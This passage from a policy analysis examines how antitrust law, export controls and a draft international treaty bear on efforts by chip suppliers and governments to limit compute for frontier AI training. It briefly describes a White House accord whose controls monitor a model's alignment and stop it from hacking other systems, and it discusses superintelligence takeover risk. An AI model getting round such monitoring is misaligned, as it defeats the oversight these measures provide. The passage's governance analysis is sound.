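| Joint refusal to supply large runs | Illegal per se if it hurts members' competitors; otherwise probably the rule of reason | Probably illegal, with the same exception |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Depends on whether each firm relies on the others signing | Depends on whether the firms coordinate through the auditor |
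| One supplier acting alone | Usually legal | Legal unless a dominant company abuses its position |

The main Asian suppliers face similar prohibitions at home. Korea can fine Samsung and SK Hynix up to 20% of the sales that a cartel affected. Its competition authority can approve some agreements in advance, for purposes such as joint research, but rarely does. Taiwan's authority can approve certain agreements that benefit the whole economy and the public interest, for up to five years at a time. TSMC would not need approval to set a limit on its own.

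Japan's law defines a cartel partly by its conflict with the public interest, which leaves slightly more room for a safety argument. In 1997 a Tokyo court considered a boycott by an association of airsoft-gun makers, which had asked dealers not to stock a non-member's guns because they did not meet the association's safety standard. The court accepted that safety was a legitimate aim but ruled against the association, partly because its own members were selling guns that broke the standard.

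### The lawsuit over pacing

Frontier laboratories already face the question of how American law treats restraint for safety. In mid-2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead responded in June that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal. A pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defection, all of which would help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Even a laboratory that expected to win might not want to spend years in court, particularly as state attorneys general do not have to follow federal policy.

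On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Suing on behalf of paying users nationwide, they argue that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed the essay. They also cite the employees' letter from July.

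The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint. They do not object if a laboratory slows down on its own, or if the laboratories ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

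Public endorsements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. The replies to Amodei set no date, limit or penalty. The subscribers would also have to estimate how much better their chatbots would otherwise have become. But companies can invite collusion in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the publisher Valassis, whose chief executive had described on an earnings call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The laboratories had also been talking privately. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Such talks are not necessarily illegal, but plaintiffs will want to know what the companies discussed.

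The suit is less than three months old, and no ruling on its merits seems to have appeared yet.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work on safety assurances.

Officials have mostly been suspicious. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later accused them of "moat-digging", or trying to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is more than Amodei's essay asked for. Europe's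 top antitrust enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI. At about the same time, a senior American official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

A compute cartel would probably meet more resistance than the laboratories did. The laboratories can at least say that they understand the dangers of their own models and want to discuss them. Chip and memory makers would be asking permission to sell less of a scarce product, and the memory makers have a record of fixing prices.

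### When owners try to restrain an industry

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states filed *Texas v. BlackRock* against the investment managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own shares in competing American coal companies. The states allege that the three used those shares to press the companies to produce less coal for the sake of the climate. BlackRock called the theory "absurd", according to ESG Today's *Texas Judge Greenlights Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street*.

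In August 2025 a federal judge allowed the antitrust claims against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street to proceed, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024). The three had joined climate initiatives in the same period and voted against directors of coal companies for disclosing too little about climate risk. The judge also treated their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign that they had agreed to act together. By the same reasoning, a sincere public statement by chip makers about the dangers of AI could become evidence against them.

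Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. For five years it may not urge any company to cut its carbon emissions, and it must stay out of organisations that advocate output targets. BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the suit. In May they argued that the chain from their investments to retail electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (Perera (2026), *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). Memory makers could make a similar argument if chatbot subscribers sued them, but not if Nvidia did, because it buys directly from them.

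The case may now lose momentum. The Texas attorney general's office leads it, and in November the Democrat Nathan Johnson won the election for attorney general (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). The other states could continue without Texas.

### Permission from the antitrust agencies

Suppliers could describe their plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which would say whether the Department intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives advisory opinions in much the same way. In April 2020 the Department quickly approved a plan by medical distributors to cooperate on scarce masks and other pandemic supplies, but those companies wanted to increase supply. A letter also does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

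The two agencies also have no general guidance on collaborations between competitors. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026). They opened an inquiry into new ones on 23 February 2026 and accepted comments until 21 May (Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026)). The FTC asked about data sharing and about competitors that deal with each other only on certain conditions, both of which would matter to a compute pact. Several commenters asked for protection for joint safety work by AI laboratories. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no draft seems to have appeared since.

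The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of them opposed a special exemption for AI safety but thought guidance would help. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the antitrust agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. If so, guidance could protect shared testing or incident reports, but it could not make an output cap lawful.

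Lawyers outside the agencies disagree about how much legal protection the laboratories need. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E thinks they already have several ways to cooperate on safety, with varying degrees of protection (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

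### Protection through government action

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers much stronger protection. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the meetings. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a serious threat from AI-driven cyberattacks might qualify. But an administration that dismisses the laboratories' concerns is unlikely to sponsor a limit on chips.

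Suppliers may jointly lobby for a legal limit, even one that would raise their profits. The Supreme Court established this immunity from antitrust law in *Noerr* (1961), a case about railroads that campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. However, the immunity does not let suppliers impose the limit themselves while they wait for legislation. The lawyers in Washington argued that it covered their boycott, but the Court disagreed because the boycott was a means of obtaining legislation rather than a result of it.

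An American state can also replace competition with regulation. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that restricted sales of raisins to support their price. The state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the companies, so California could not approve a cartel of chip makers and then leave it unsupervised. Federal law might also override a state limit on a national market.

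A foreign government's order may protect companies too. In 2013, American vitamin C buyers won a $147 million judgment against two Chinese companies for fixing prices and limiting exports. The companies said China had required this, and in 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for Chinese law. If Taiwan ordered TSMC to limit its production of accelerators, TSMC could offer a similar defence. Encouragement alone would probably not be enough.

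OPEC's protection comes from a related rule, the act-of-state doctrine, under which American courts do not judge a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. An American labour union sued OPEC in 1978, and an appeals court rejected the case under the doctrine in 1981. In 2011 another court dismissed claims that oil companies had conspired with OPEC's members, because it would have had to judge those governments' oil policies. Nvidia and Google could not use the doctrine to defend a pact of their own, since they would need governments to make the decisions.

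Congress could exempt a private pact from antitrust law. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in this year's annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley has since said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate. An exemption for safety talks between laboratories would also not cover chip makers unless Congress included them.

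An exemption would also leave the suppliers free to break their agreement. If Congress instead required them to refuse certain customers, they would need no exemption, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, but considers it the least likely in the near term.

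## Could governments make the limits hold?

Besides protecting suppliers from antitrust suits, a legal duty to refuse certain customers would make cheating less profitable. In the four-firm example with a safety cap of 20 units, a firm that defects earns 1,056 in the first year instead of 300. Suppose a government catches a share p of the firms that cheat and fines each of them F. Even a firm that cares only about this year's profit will respect the cap if

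p × F ≥ D − C

where D is the defector's profit and C the profit of a firm that complies. If the government catches half the cheats, a fine of 1,512 is enough. A cap of 12 units, at which every firm would earn more if the pact collapsed, needs a fine of 2,112. With large enough fines, a government can enforce a limit that suppliers would never keep to for profit.

The United States has already punished one of the world's three hard disk manufacturers for breaking export restrictions. In August 2020 it extended its restrictions on Huawei to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling hard disks to Huawei, but Seagate continued for about a year and became Huawei's only supplier. In 2023 the Commerce Department fined Seagate $300 million, more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. The fine came more than two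 years after those sales began, and a laboratory could finish several frontier training runs in that time.

Governments can bind suppliers that have not joined a private pact, which the pact itself cannot do. The US government, for example, can restrict which customers TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes advanced chips for.

If governments enforce the limits, the incentive to defect passes from firms to states. Each government would like the others to observe the limits while its own companies keep selling chips and its own laboratories keep training models.

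### Export controls

The largest attempt so far to restrict compute through its suppliers is aimed at China. In October 2022 the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and the tools for making them. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

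These controls coordinate suppliers in three countries, but they do not limit a laboratory in California. In a shortage, they may leave more chips for American buyers. The Biden administration came closer to a quota system in January 2025 with its AI diffusion rule, which would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027 unless they qualified for more. The United States and 18 partners would have had no cap. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

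In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. A government that takes a share of the sales has a financial reason to let them grow. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Washington still considers H200 exports to China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling the chips there.

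Enforcement has wavered too. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms in November, but *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) also describes documents in which the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

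That month the government tried to close the loophole that lets Chinese developers rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Bureau is part of the Commerce Department. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), sellers need new licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

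The rule is unusually close to what a limit on frontier training would need. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from those countries to train advanced models on American chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. A domestic version could ask the same firms to find out who is planning a very large training run.

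### The bills in Congress

Three more export bills became part of the Senate's annual defence bill in July, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to be included in the final package, which Congress was expected to release within days and still has to pass.

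| Bill | Main provisions | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Nvidia lobbied against a similar measure in 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips shipped abroad | The chip industry's trade group doubts that tracking would work |
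| MATCH Act | Gives allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools, and makes firms such as ASML seek permission to service restricted tools in China | The Netherlands and several other EU countries |

ASML has the most to lose from the MATCH Act. China provides about a fifth of its revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch objections. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, saying controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Germany has its own interest in the matter because ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German.

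European governments also see less reason to hold China back. Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the EU benefits when Chinese models compete with closed American ones, and that Beijing might retaliate against the Netherlands. In 2025 European companies suffered when China restricted rare earth exports in a dispute with the United States. Europe might prefer a worldwide limit on frontier training, since it would not simply protect the American lead. But that limit could cost ASML sales in Taiwan, Korea and the United States as well as China.

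Even if the MATCH Act passes, the White House can decide how strictly to apply it. A supplier that gave up Chinese sales would have no guarantee that the next administration, or even this one, would hold its competitors to the same rule.

Tracking chips is probably easier than the industry has admitted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called a bill's proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would accept inspections, company statements or a signal from the chip.

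On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Knowing a chip's location would help officials find smuggled hardware, but not detect a forbidden training run in a legitimate data centre.

### The White House Accord

Trump has shown no interest in using these powers to slow American laboratories. On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing Amodei's pacing essay, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

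Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
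4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

These terms concern companies as developers, and none of them limits compute, chip sales or the pace of development. Huang's signature therefore did not commit Nvidia to refusing any customer.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Five leading developers and the largest chip supplier could in principle discuss compute at those meetings, but a presidential signature does not exempt them from antitrust law.

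A binding international limit looks even further away. At a summit in India in February, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi have met repeatedly in 2026, but they do not seem to have agreed on any limit on AI development. Senate Democrats used the two leaders' September meeting to press Trump over export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

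### From reporting thresholds to a ban

Several governments have used training compute, measured in FLOP, to decide which models get extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and imposes extra duties on its developer. In 2023 Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California used the same threshold in a safety law it passed later that year. A developer may exceed any of these thresholds if it meets the accompanying duties.

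Other proposals would ban training runs above a compute threshold. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, for example, has suggested a limit of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless developers first learn to control it, want a much lower ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers could use up to 10^23 FLOP to continue training an existing model.

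The treaty would rely on control of the chips:

1. Intelligence and police agencies find existing AI chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections.
2. Inspectors follow new chips through the supply chain, starting with the few firms that make them.
3. Owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.
4. Inspectors check there whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they need physical access, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the work.
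5. Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, members begin with diplomacy and sanctions and may go on to disrupt the project.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations but almost five years to reach 10^24. Ten such clusters secretly working together could reach 10^24 in six months, so the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to share a job.

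Better algorithms would soon make that limit too loose. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Keeping the same safety margin would mean shrinking the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to one after two and a half. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would interview researchers to check that they were not working on forbidden topics. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They call the restriction regrettable but necessary.

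### Would countries join and comply?

Whether a government would hold back depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10, while if both race, neither gains an advantage. The chance of a catastrophe, in which each country would lose K, is 10% if one country races and 15% if both do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
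|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 − 0.1K |
| Race | 10 − 0.1K | −0.15K |

Whatever its rival does, each country does better by racing if K is below 100 and by holding back if K is above 200. Between 100 and 200, each would hold back only if it trusted the other to do the same. Inspections matter most in that range because they can build this trust, but they cannot persuade a leader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero.

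Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign an agreement. They argue that even a 10% risk of extinction should be enough to persuade leaders once they understand it, and propose starting with less demanding transparency measures. Smaller countries that joined would get security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, and those that refused would face sanctions. The United States and China would need to pause together because a pause by the United States alone would, by the draft's estimate, last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

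The search for existing chips is the weakest part of the plan. Suppliers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If inspectors had found 99% of them, the missing 200,000 could still have completed a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours. A hidden project would need to run for longer to overtake today's models, and its power supply might reveal it. But smugglers have already moved more than 200,000 chips to China. Scher and colleagues also concede that a country could openly leave the treaty and use its chips before the others stopped it. Dismantling the chips and factories would give the others much more warning, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

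The draft may also have come too late. It was meant to stop AI development before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Amodei says AI systems are already doing a growing share of AI research. Controls on running models would affect far more people, and Scher and colleagues expect them to be more invasive.

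### Who gets the power?

Whoever can deny compute to a laboratory has power over one of the most valuable industries in the world. Sastry and colleagues, who generally favour using compute to govern AI, list centralisation of power among its main risks. Under a private pact, a handful of executives could decide which laboratories may train frontier models. Voters could not remove these executives, and some of their companies own or invest in laboratories.

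A government limit can also entrench the companies already ahead. Under the draft treaty, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep selling models they trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, while nobody else could train a competitor. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage, because anyone with enough permitted hardware can run them. Governments could also regulate what the incumbents charge, but that would give officials even more power.

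The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, and could keep the council small. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who has the power to stop AI development. Other countries might resent it as a permanent privilege, much as many resent the status that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives to five nuclear-weapon states.

Their main answer is that the race threatens liberty more than the treaty does. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some research, and that narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries could prevent abuse.

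This answer is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. The surveillance would begin immediately, but it would have protected nobody if superintelligence turned out to be decades away or impossible. The scope of the controls also matters. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the rules regularly. A domestic limit on runs above 10^27 FLOP could follow that advice and affect only a few companies. The 16-chip limit would affect many universities and small businesses, and the research restrictions would affect even people who own no chips.

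### Suppliers as rule-makers or enforcers

Suppliers would identify customers, count chips and refuse some orders in much the same way under a private pact or a public rule. Banks already do comparable work when they check their customers for money laundering. Governments define laundering and can impose heavy financial penalties on banks that neglect the checks. For example, TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

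| | Suppliers make the rules | Suppliers enforce public rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The firms, by negotiation | A legislature or regulator |
| Penalty for a firm that cheats | The others stop cooperating, or it forfeits a deposit | Fines, prison or the loss of export licences |
| Suppliers that did not agree | Free to sell | Bound if they are within the government's reach |
| How a refused laboratory can respond | Go to another supplier or sue | Appeal to the regulator or a court |
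| Most likely cause of failure | A firm wants more sales | A government changes its mind, or another refuses to cooperate |

Suppliers have little reason to look hard for violations, because finding one can lose them a customer. Public enforcement therefore works only if officials check on the suppliers. In a statement quoted by ABC News, the Commerce and Justice departments said the government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the following month.

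A government that wanted to limit frontier training at home could license the laboratories directly and check their reports against suppliers' records. Unlike the members of a private pact, it could also authorise its officials to inspect Google's data centres without Google's consent.
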